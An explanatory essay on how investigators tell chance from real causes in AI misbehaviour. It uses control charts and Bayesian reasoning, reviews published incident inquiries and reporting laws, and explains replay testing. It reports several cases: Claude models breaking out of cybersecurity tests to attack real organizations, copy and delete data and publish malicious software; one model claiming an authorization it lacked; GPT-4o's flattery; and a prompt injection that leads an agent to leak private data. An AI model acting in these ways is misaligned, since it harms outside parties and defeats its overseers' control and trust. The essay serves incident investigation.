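Investigators can do harm by treating a common cause as a special one. Deming demonstrated this with an experiment that he credited to the statistician Lloyd Nelson. Someone drops a marble through a funnel, aiming at a target on the table below, and marks where it comes to rest. Olsen lists four rules for what to do before the next drop:

1. Leave the funnel where it is.
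2. Move the funnel from its current position to correct the last error. If the marble landed 3 cm too far to the right, move the funnel 3 cm to the left.
3. Do the same, but measure the move from the target rather than from the funnel's current position.
4. Put the funnel directly over the place where the last marble landed.

Leaving the funnel alone gives the best results. The algebra shows why correcting each error makes things worse. Let eₖ be the random error on drop k, measured from the point below the funnel. If the funnel starts over the target, the first marble lands at e₁ and rule 2 moves the funnel to −e₁. The second marble lands at e₂ − e₁, so the funnel moves by e₁ − e₂, which puts it at −e₂. From then on, every marble lands at

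eₖ − eₖ₋₁

Each result contains its own error and the previous one, so the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is twice as large as under rule 1, as Minitab's *Demonstration of the Deming funnel experiment* notes. The marbles therefore spread out about 41 per cent more. Under rules 3 and 4, the errors accumulate and the marbles eventually wander far from the target.

The Deming Institute lists similar mistakes by managers, such as changing a policy because of the latest staff survey. Deming called this *tampering*. A developer would be tampering if it made a chatbot stricter after a day with four harmful outputs and more permissive after a day with none. If the expected number had been two a day all along, these changes would only make it swing up and down.

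The comparison isn't exact, because a developer is more likely to tighten the rules after a bad day than to loosen them after a good one. Repeated tightening would probably reduce harmful outputs, but the chatbot would also refuse more legitimate requests, and nobody would know which changes had helped.

Someone who leaves the funnel alone can still improve the results by changing the apparatus itself, as Minitab advises. The Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* describes a test with a toy catapult. Variation was greatest when volunteers adjusted their aim as they saw fit, and it fell sharply when the team kept the catapult still and launched every shot in the same way. For model A, the apparatus is the training and the temperature setting.

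Frequent adjustment is sometimes right. MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, points out that factories with continuous processes have adjusted them for decades with excellent results. The funnel's errors are independent, so the last one doesn't help predict the next. In a chemical plant, a tank that is too hot now will usually still be too hot in a minute, so it makes sense to cool it. Similarly, if a method of tricking a chatbot is spreading among users, today's failures help predict tomorrow's, and the developer should respond.

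### Four harmful outputs or nine?

For the chatbot with two harmful outputs expected in a million conversations, the *Poisson distribution* gives the probability of each possible count. It applies when events are rare and independent. If the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

If a model has a million conversations a day and produces an average of two harmful outputs a day (λ = 2), the probability of four or more in a day is about 0.14. That is one day in seven, so a day with four gives the developer no reason to think that anything has changed. The probability of nine or more is about 0.0002, or one day in more than 11 years.

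The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of λ, so Shewhart's upper limit would be 2 + 3 × √2, or about 6.2. Seven or more harmful outputs would exceed it.

A control chart tests only whether the count fits the old rate. To find out how likely a particular fault is, the investigator needs a rival hypothesis and a prior, as in the case of the loaded die. Suppose there is a known kind of fault that would raise the expected number from two to ten, and the probability that it is present on a given day is 1 per cent. Dividing the Poisson probability for λ = 10 by the one for λ = 2 shows how much a count of k favours the fault:

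ratio = 5ᵏ × e^(−8)

For nine harmful outputs, the ratio is about 655. The odds of the fault were 1 to 99 beforehand, so they are now 655 to 99, and its probability is about 87 per cent. For four harmful outputs, the ratio is only 0.21, and the probability falls from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. It falls even though four is twice the usual number, because a system with this fault would rarely produce so few.

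| Harmful outputs | Probability of this many or more without the fault | Probability of the fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.02 | 5% |
| 7 | 0.005 | 21% |
| 8 | 0.001 | 57% |
| 9 | 0.0002 | 87% |

Researchers in many fields treat a result as significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme no more than about 5 per cent of the time. Five harmful outputs roughly meet that standard, yet they do not change the probability of the fault. Seven are outside the control limit, but the fault is still probably absent. The figure of 0.005 is the probability of seven or more harmful outputs if the system is working normally, not the probability that it is working normally.

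How probable a fault is after nine harmful outputs depends heavily on its prior probability. If the prior were 1 in 10,000, the outputs would raise the probability to only about 6 per cent. If it were 10 per cent, they would raise it to almost 99 per cent. The prior should therefore reflect what the investigator knows apart from the count. If engineers replaced the serving code that morning, and one in ten such changes has caused trouble before, 10 per cent is more sensible than 1 per cent.

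The strength of the evidence also depends on which fault the investigator is considering. Four harmful outputs are evidence against a fault that yields ten per million, but weak evidence for one that yields four, raising its probability from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. Small faults take longer to detect, and combining counts from several days can reveal a fault that a single day's count would miss. Six harmful outputs in one day are within the control limit, but six on each of three consecutive days would raise the probability of the larger fault from 1 per cent to about 59 per cent, if that fault would have lasted all three days.

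The law of truly large numbers also applies to control charts. A developer might track 200 kinds of harmful output, each expected to occur twice a day on average. If the counts are independent, one of the 200 will reach nine in a day by chance about every three weeks.

### When the expected number is uncertain

These calculations assume that the expected number stays at two and that the investigator knows it. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that users and systems can't be relied on to stay the same. People change what they ask, new groups of users arrive, companies update their models, and each answer affects what the user writes next. Xie therefore proposes monitoring whole interactions over time and raising an alarm when a running score passes a threshold. But the threshold must come from a reference period, and the alarm rate is right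 only while conditions resemble that period.

Changes in traffic can make large counts far more common. Suppose the expected number of harmful outputs is one a day on four days out of five and six on the fifth, perhaps because more people then ask about dangerous subjects. The average is still two a day, but the probability of nine or more on a randomly chosen day is now about 3 per cent, or about once a month instead of once in 11 years. The increase in risky questions has a cause, but that cause isn't a fault in the model.

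Outputs that depend on each other can inflate the count of harmful ones. If one user gets a harmful answer and asks for it to be rewritten eight times, the log may contain nine harmful outputs from a single lapse. Counting affected conversations instead of outputs would avoid this. A count can also rise because a news story encouraged more people to report harmful answers, or because the developer installed a better detector.

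For a new model, nobody may know the usual rate of harmful outputs. Finding none in testing before release doesn't establish that rate, since a model that produces ten per million queries has about a 37 per cent chance of producing none in 100,000 test queries. Nine harmful outputs in the first million conversations after release could just as well be the first good measurement of the model's usual rate.

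Records from actual use can provide a baseline. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) recommends keeping a model's earlier distributions of responses and measuring how far later ones differ from them. When data are scarce, it suggests grouping interactions with similar meanings. Grouping gives larger samples but assumes that the interactions in a group are equivalent. If only one wording of a question triggers harmful answers, grouping it with 99 harmless wordings could hide the problem.

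A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss a gradual change. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated groups of AI agents that learn from their surroundings. A monitor with a fixed baseline raised alarms about legitimate learning, while one whose baseline adapted to recent behaviour missed agents that turned against the group slowly enough. Helm and colleagues suspect that every monitor faces this trade-off. A developer who recalculates the normal number of harmful outputs each month could accept a steady rise without an alarm, much as NASA came to accept damage to the shuttle's O-rings.

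The rarest harms may happen too seldom to chart. Suppose a developer expects a certain kind of output once in 100 years, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a fault that would produce it once a year on average. If exactly one such output appears in the first year, the probability of the fault rises to about 27 per cent. That is a large increase from one event, but it depends on numbers that may be little better than guesses.

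When the harm is severe, an inquiry can be worthwhile even if a fault is unlikely. Shewhart set his limits to balance the cost of needless searches against the cost of missed trouble, and the same reasoning supports a lower threshold when more is at stake. If an inquiry costs $10,000 and the probability of a fault is 0.2 per cent, the inquiry pays for itself on average if finding the fault would prevent more than $5 million of harm. A single usable recipe for a biological weapon is enough to justify an inquiry, without waiting for nine.

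## What have companies found when they traced strange outputs?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have published inquiries into strange outputs. Between them, they blame rewards used in training, instructions given to the model, and faults in the software and servers that run it. The published cases can't show how often a strange output has such a cause, because companies have little reason to publish an inquiry that found nothing.

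### Rewards that taught the wrong habit

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

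One "little goblin" in an answer isn't evidence of anything, but chance can't explain a rise like this on a service of ChatGPT's size. If the word had appeared 10,000 times in the weeks before the launch, chance would typically have changed the next count by about a hundred, whereas this rise would have added 17,500. Users could still have caused it, for instance if a game about goblins had become popular. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed by the rise.

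Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI investigated the source. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of these was "Nerdy", whose instructions were to be playful and acknowledge the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality. OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly across responses.

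The instructions partly explained the goblins, but not why mentions of them increased from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers score a model's answers and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Staff compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned them. If these mentions had no effect on the scores, the figure should have been about 50 per cent.

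This comparison doesn't show whether the reward favoured the creatures or the playful writing they tended to appear in. Either way, the reward would have made goblins more common. OpenAI could have distinguished the two possibilities by rescoring the same answers with each goblin replaced by something duller.

ChatGPT also mentioned goblins to users who hadn't chosen Nerdy, although the reward applied only to that personality. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. It concluded that the habit had spread beyond Nerdy. The model's own answers may have helped spread it, because developers reuse some of them as examples for later training. The examples for GPT-5.5 included many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found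 that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. This is weak evidence that the reward caused them, because the personality produced two-thirds of the mentions and retiring it would have reduced them whatever the cause. GPT-5.5 is more informative, because it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did despite never having a Nerdy personality. This fits the idea that the habit had spread in training. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the account contains no figures for a model trained after the fix.

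A year earlier, OpenAI had blamed rewards for a more serious problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that reached all users on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. After two days of watching user feedback and internal signals, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version.

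The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably made this worse, since users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's first explanation, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, was simply that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

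OpenAI didn't publish how often the model flattered users before or after the update, so the evidence against chance is the timing and the number of people who noticed. Restoring the old model undid every change at once, so it couldn't show which ones mattered. To find out how much each change contributed, OpenAI would have had to train and compare a model for every combination of changes, which means eight models for even three changes.

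### Instructions that should not have been there

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies, some to people who hadn't asked for anything like that. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally restored disused instructions to Grok's prompt. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI took the chatbot offline.

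xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time, to find out which instructions caused the outputs. It named three. The first was to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second was to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to echo any hate speech already in the thread. The company removed the old instructions, reworked the system and published Grok's new prompt.

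Ablations are better evidence than the comparisons in the goblin case, because the investigator changes the suspected cause and keeps everything else the same. But xAI gave no counts, so nobody outside the company knows how often Grok wrote such posts with and without each line. An ablation that removes a line can also show only that the line was needed, not that it was enough, since another model with the same three lines might have been rude without writing such posts.

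Elon Musk, who owns xAI, seemed to think the model was also a cause. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes a 12 July post in which he said he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also thinks training probably played a part. She also points to a different instruction, which xAI had added to Grok's published prompt a few days before the posts, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

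If the posts needed both the old instructions and something in the training, people will tend to name the instructions as the cause, because they are more abnormal. Removing the instructions would stop the posts, but another careless line about tone might start them again.

### Faults in the servers

In August and early September 2025, users reported that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers than before. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) says that this looked at first like normal variation. Anthropic eventually found three unrelated faults, whose effects The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes:

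| Fault | Where and when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August | Requests went to the wrong servers |
| Misconfigured servers | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Odd characters or broken code in answers |
| Compiler bug in the step that finds the highest-scoring tokens | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks | Weaker responses chosen too often |

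A compiler is a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. None of the three faults was in a model's weights.

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each fault had different symptoms on different hardware. The company said the resulting mix of complaints "didn't point to any single cause". A fault can also be hard to see in the overall rate of bad answers, which rises by only a tenth if one machine in ten doubles its rate. Grouping the answers by kind of server, using Shewhart's subgroups, would show the fault more clearly.

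According to a notice quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic status*, a bug affected Sonnet 4 from 5 August, and its impact increased from 29 August. For more than three weeks before the increase, it affected few enough requests to pass as ordinary variation.

For the compiler bug, Anthropic published code that reproduces the error. InfoQ quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who complained that the code only prints its results and isn't a proper automated test. The code is still very strong evidence of the cause, because anyone with the right chip can use it to reproduce the fault on demand. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's status page for the incident, reported on 12 September that the company had found the root causes, deployed mitigations for each and saw no ongoing issues. Anthropic also promised more sensitive tests and better tools for following up users' complaints.

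### A message without a published cause

In November 2024 a graduate student in Michigan was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the problems of ageing adults. Gemini told him that he was a burden on society and a stain on the universe, and ended with "Please die. Please." CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* reports Google's reply that large language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses", that this was an example, and that the company had acted to prevent similar outputs. Google doesn't appear to have published a cause.

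In its reply, Google treats the message as an expected draw but gives no evidence for this view. It could have said how often the same conversation led to such a message and whether it had looked for a trigger. "Non-sensical" is also an odd description of a coherent message.

Some users thought there was a trigger. According to PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self-harm* (2024), one of them wrote on X that the messages came "pretty often if you have 1 trailing space", and that waiting or changing accounts made them stop. This is weak evidence, since nobody recorded how many attempts had failed. Some other examples came from continuing the original conversation, where Gemini's earlier threat made further threats more likely. But if a trailing space did make these messages common, the original message was not a fluke, and Google could easily have confirmed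 that.

Others guessed at causes in the training data. In a discussion called *Why is Gemini telling the user to die?*, one person suggested that the long series of repetitive questions resembled a science-fiction story in which the AI finally snaps. Another noticed that some of the homework was about abuse and thought Gemini might have been giving an example of it. Both guesses were bound to fit the message because the people making them had already read it, and nobody tested either one.

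Outsiders can investigate strange behaviour much further when a company releases a model's weights, as *Gemma Needs Help* shows. Google's Gemini had become known for bouts of self-loathing when it failed at a task. In August 2025 a Google employee called this an "annoying infinite looping bug", according to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* (2025). *Gemma Needs Help* found similar behaviour in Gemma, a family of models that Google lets anyone download. The researchers gave nine models questions and kept rejecting their answers. By the eighth rejection, more than 70 per cent of Gemma 27B's responses expressed strong distress, compared with less than 1 per cent for other companies' models.

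When the researchers replied "Ok" instead of "Wrong, try again", the distress almost disappeared, even on puzzles that had no solution. After only the first stage of training, Gemma and two rival model families behaved much alike, so the later stage seemed to be responsible. Retraining Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated responses cut the rate of strong distress from 35 to 0.3 per cent. But this is weak evidence about the cause, because the retraining might have worked whatever the cause was. The comparison between the two stages of training is better evidence.

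### Which findings explain a single output?

A cause explains a particular output well if the output would almost never have occurred without it. Suppose a cause raises the rate of some output from r₀ to r₁. If the old outputs would have continued at the old rate, the share of the new total that is due to the cause is

1 − r₀ / r₁

Use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, so the share of uses that were extra is 1 − 100/275, or about 64 per cent. Seven of every 11 uses were extra and four would have occurred anyway, but nobody can tell which were which. For "gremlin" the share is 34 per cent. For "goblin" in Nerdy responses it could be as high as 99 per cent, provided that people who choose that personality don't talk about goblins more than others do.

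| Case | Kind of cause | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's odd characters | Serving fault | A single output, if a log shows that a misconfigured server produced it |
| Claude's weaker answers | Serving fault | The rate, since Claude also gave some weak answers before |
| Grok's extremist posts | Changed instructions | Probably single posts, if they were very rare without the old lines |
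| GPT-4o's flattery | Training rewards | The rate |
| Goblins | Training rewards | The rate, and most single mentions under Nerdy |
| Gemini's threat | None published | Neither |

Even in the cases at the top of the table, the cause doesn't explain the exact words. The particular vile things Grok wrote on 8 July also depended on random sampling and on the posts it was answering.

### Where an inquiry stops

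OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward and stopped. It could have gone on to ask why nobody had checked the reward for odd preferences, or why ChatGPT needed personalities at all. In a 1990 paper on accident analysis, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued that the facts of an accident never determine where an investigation should stop. People stop when they run out of information or reach either something abnormal that looks familiar or something they know how to fix, and they then call the last cause they found the root cause.

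Richard Cook, an American physician who studied safety in hospitals, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that well-defended systems fail only when several small faults combine, none of which would have been enough alone. He thought it was wrong to call any one of them the root cause, and that people do so because they want something to blame.

GPT-4o's flattery fits Cook's description. Several changes combined to produce it. OpenAI had no test for flattery before release, and the results of its general tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. An engineer could name the new reward as the root cause, a tester could name the missing test, and a manager could name the decision to release.

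Grok's case suggests that a company can also stop tracing the cause at a point that is convenient for it. Three lines of old text are easy to delete, and blaming them keeps the company's training methods out of the explanation.

Still, every inquiry has to stop somewhere. A factor is a good place to stop if somebody can change it, if changing it lowers the failure rate, and if the change would also help in situations other than the one that led to the inquiry. An investigator can check the effect on the rate by making the change and counting failures again. Anthropic's compiler bug is a good place to stop because it can be fixed without a theory of why compilers have bugs. The three lines in Grok's prompt were a good place to stop if the aim was to end the posts that day, but a poor one for preventing similar posts later if Grok's training meant that a few words about tone could lead it to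 praise Hitler.

This reply doesn't show that there is only one root cause, because several factors can pass the test. Sometimes the best thing to fix didn't contribute to the behaviour at all. The lack of a flattery test didn't make GPT-4o flatter anyone, but adding one could catch future updates that cause flattery for quite different reasons.

The possible fixes also depend on who is making them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an agent that reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The developer could screen the agent's inputs better, and whoever runs the agent could block the website. Ezell and colleagues borrow from aviation, where investigators follow a chain of causes from an airline's management to a pilot's mistake. For AI agents, the chain runs from system factors, such as training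 and design, through contextual factors, such as the task and the tools, to cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request.

Investigators testing ideas about these factors need records that public incident databases seldom contain. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep logs of an agent's actions, documentation of the system and details of its tools, and to share them with investigators on request. The agent's written reasoning is also useful because it can show how a hidden instruction came to influence the agent's actions. The Claude faults suggest also recording which server and software version handled each request.

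The three kinds of factor do not include chance. Every agent has training, a task and tools, so an investigator who works through the list will find a plausible factor behind any incident, even one that happened by chance. A useful record would therefore also include how often the same system did the same kind of work without failing.

### What the law requires reports to say

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) specifies what to report. Signing the code is voluntary, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance.

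Under the Code, a company must file a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It must describe the chain of events that led to the incident, but it needn't identify a cause. Within 60 days of the incident being resolved, the company must file a final report containing "a root cause analysis". The analysis must cover the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failure of the safeguards. The company must also report related patterns, such as data on near misses.

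These requirements allow for more than one cause, despite the phrase "root cause". They refer to "factors" in the plural, and the patterns could include a failure rate. Companies report to the best of their knowledge and must say what information they lack. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, even if no one has explained it. But the Code has no item for reporting that a company looked for a trigger and found only a steady failure rate. Commenting on an earlier draft, Ezell and colleagues complained that the EU had not said how to carry out a root cause analysis.

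Providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring, have a separate duty under *Article 73* (2024) of the Act. They must report a serious incident once they establish a causal link between it and their system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. That link is between the system and the harm, so a provider can't avoid reporting by arguing that the output was a rare draw. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says the first report may be incomplete, but the provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

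California asks for much less. Its law SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state's reporting form has to cover four things:

- the date of the incident
- why it qualifies as a critical safety incident
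- a short, plain description
- whether it involved the company's internal use of a model

A company may add findings about the cause in an amended report, but it doesn't have to. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the emergency office must publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, covering only deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. The goblins, the flattery and even Grok's posts would not have counted, so this law would not have required OpenAI or xAI to explain them.

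In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of reporting criteria on ten incidents. They criticize both laws for judging incidents one at a time. EU rules require banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause, and Gomez and colleagues suggest the same for AI. Some harms also have no clear beginning. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. For such a harm, they argue that the useful trigger is "an abnormal change in its rate, severity, or distribution".

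The two proposals suit different stages of an inquiry. Regulators can track a rate before anyone knows the cause, but they can group incidents by root cause only after someone has found it. OpenAI noticed that goblins had become more common months before it knew about the reward, which it found by checking where the extra goblins appeared.

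## Can replaying an incident show whether it was a fluke?

Google could have tested whether Gemini's threat to a student was a fluke by running the same conversation a few thousand more times. Researchers call this replay, or resampling. An investigator restarts the model from a saved point in a transcript, lets it continue with fresh random numbers, and counts how often it repeats the act. This count estimates how likely the act was. The investigator then edits one thing, such as a phrase in the prompt, and counts again. If the two counts clearly differ, the edited factor was a *difference-maker*, meaning that changing it changed the probability of the act.

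### Where to restart

The original incident doesn't count as one of the replays, because the investigator chose it for its bad ending. Harmless replays can show that the risk is low, but not that it is zero. If 300 replays produce nothing harmful, the risk is probably below 1 per cent, since a 1 per cent risk would produce at least one harmful output in 300 replays about 95 per cent of the time. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 harmless replays.

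The result also depends on where the replay starts. Suppose a chatbot explains how to make chlorine gas once in 100,000 attempts, nearly always after opening with "Sure". It will almost never give the explanation if restarted before its first word, but it may do so nine times in ten if restarted just after "Sure". The first rate is the query risk, and the second is the risk once the reply has opened with "Sure". An investigator can find the step at which the risk jumped by restarting from successive points in the reply.

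Testing an edit takes far fewer replays when they start late in the incident. To show that an edit halves a risk of 1 in 10,000, an investigator needs about half a million replays of each version. If the risk has already risen to 1 in 2 by the point where the replays start, about 60 of each are enough. But a late replay keeps everything the model did before that point, so the investigator may learn what kept the model going without learning what started it.

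Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because an agent's next step depends on what other computers send back. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why models misbehave, says that companies need to save at least the message history and a snapshot of the files. Even then, the agent may have used live services that nobody can reset, whose replies the essay suggests simulating with a language model.

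### Four break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

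All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organization's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look. They told Claude it had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration, it did.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public library, where 15 outside systems installed it, then entered a security company's database | Time ran out |
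| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's, copied users' data and deleted records | The company's system stopped responding |
| Internal research model | Entered an unrelated organization's system after its own target went offline | The model stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Entered an unrelated organization's system after trying and failing to abandon a broken task | It used up its token budget |

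In July Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that surrounds a model in a test. The models had been misinformed about their situation, and their written reasoning mostly described the real systems as parts of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped on its own once it recognized a real company. It said this fit a pattern of more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

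In September Anthropic gave a different diagnosis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It described two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

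The known facts of the three break-ins had hardly changed in six weeks. The diagnosis changed because of a closer reading of the transcripts, questions put to the models partway through, tools that read a model's internal activations, and replays. Anthropic has not yet studied the fourth incident in the same depth.

### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. To check whether the model could have recognised that it was real, Anthropic first showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each reply that the original had received from other computers, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the replies to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the original had clearly judged only three replies, or about 1 per cent, that way. It had treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation and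 had not addressed the question for the rest.

The test may have caused part of that gap, because the copies had to answer a question that the original did not have to answer. But the original had also interpreted most of the evidence the opposite way.

Anthropic then replayed two moments early in the run, adding signs that the setting was real or signs that it was fake. One was just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software. In replays from that point, it wrote that the target might be real about 11 per cent of the time with no edit and about 88 per cent of the time with the signs of reality added. But it went on acting outside the test in about 45 per cent of replays, whichever version it saw.

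If the model had acted as it did because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious. Anthropic changed this suspected cause, and the behaviour stayed the same, which is the best evidence for the September diagnosis. By Salmon's test, the doubts that Mythos 5 expressed were irrelevant to what it did, just as the vitamin C was irrelevant to the cold.

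The model's belief about whether it was on the real internet did make some difference. When Anthropic added a line stating that the machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the software by the original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. Serious doubt about whether the internet was real had not been enough to stop it from using that route. We would call a person reckless for demolishing a building that might have people inside, even if they would stop on seeing someone at a window.

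Another experiment tested the influence of the model's own earlier steps. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the point where the replay began:

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

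Three turns of the model's own activity undid more than half the effect of a direct instruction. Anthropic calls this momentum and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it replayed. It resembles the feedback that Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2, where text the model had already written made more of the same likely. Momentum is also a reason for caution about the replays, because a model that inherits 60 steps towards a break-in may continue partly because of those steps. Its behaviour from that point is therefore weaker evidence of how often it would have started towards a break-in.

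### Another model, another cause

Opus 4.7 had written during its attack that the company was real, so a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation could not explain what it did. When Anthropic replayed the moment when the model found the company's website, the model took some action against the site in about 69 per cent of replays. Adding a public record showing that the business was several years old left the rate at 67 per cent. Adding a banner that said access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 per cent, and nearly all the remaining actions were reading pages or data. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

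The percentages fit 48 replays of each version. If that was the number, the business record was associated with one fewer replay in which the model acted, which could easily be chance, and the banner with 22 fewer, which could not.

The difference-maker for Opus 4.7 was therefore permission. It usually said that it was authorized to enter the system, but when asked who had authorized it, it always conceded that nobody had. It raised the question unprompted in only 1.5 per cent of replays. An investigator who had accepted the explanation that "the models thought it was a simulation" would have proposed a remedy such as clearer signs of what is real, which would not have changed this model's behaviour.

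The July and September diagnoses can both be true, because each attack needed an open connection and a model willing to use it. Anthropic still says that none of the attacks would have happened in a properly isolated test. The causal-strength formula would assign more strength to the connection if an open connection was rarer than a willing model. The replays gave an estimate of how likely the model was to use an open connection, and the estimate was high.

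### A lucky stop

The research model's decision to stop was the most reassuring event in the July account. It had gone through a neighbouring organization's systems, noticed the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and left it alone. Anthropic repeatedly restarted the model from that moment, letting it take up to ten more actions each time. The model backed off in 5.5 per cent of replays and carried on in the other 94.5 per cent.

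July's evidence that newer models behave better had rested partly on one favourable draw. People look for a cause when something goes wrong and are less likely to ask whether a good outcome was a fluke, but replay works equally well for good and bad outcomes.

The stop had a cause in the sense that it depended on the evidence. The model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one or made other details look fake. It also never stopped when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the internet was simulated, and it always stopped when the statement said the company was real. But a drop from 5.5 per cent to zero is hard to establish with few replays. If the true rate were still 5.5 per cent, a set of 20 replays would contain no stops about a third of the time, but that would happen less than 0.4 per cent of the time with a set of 100.

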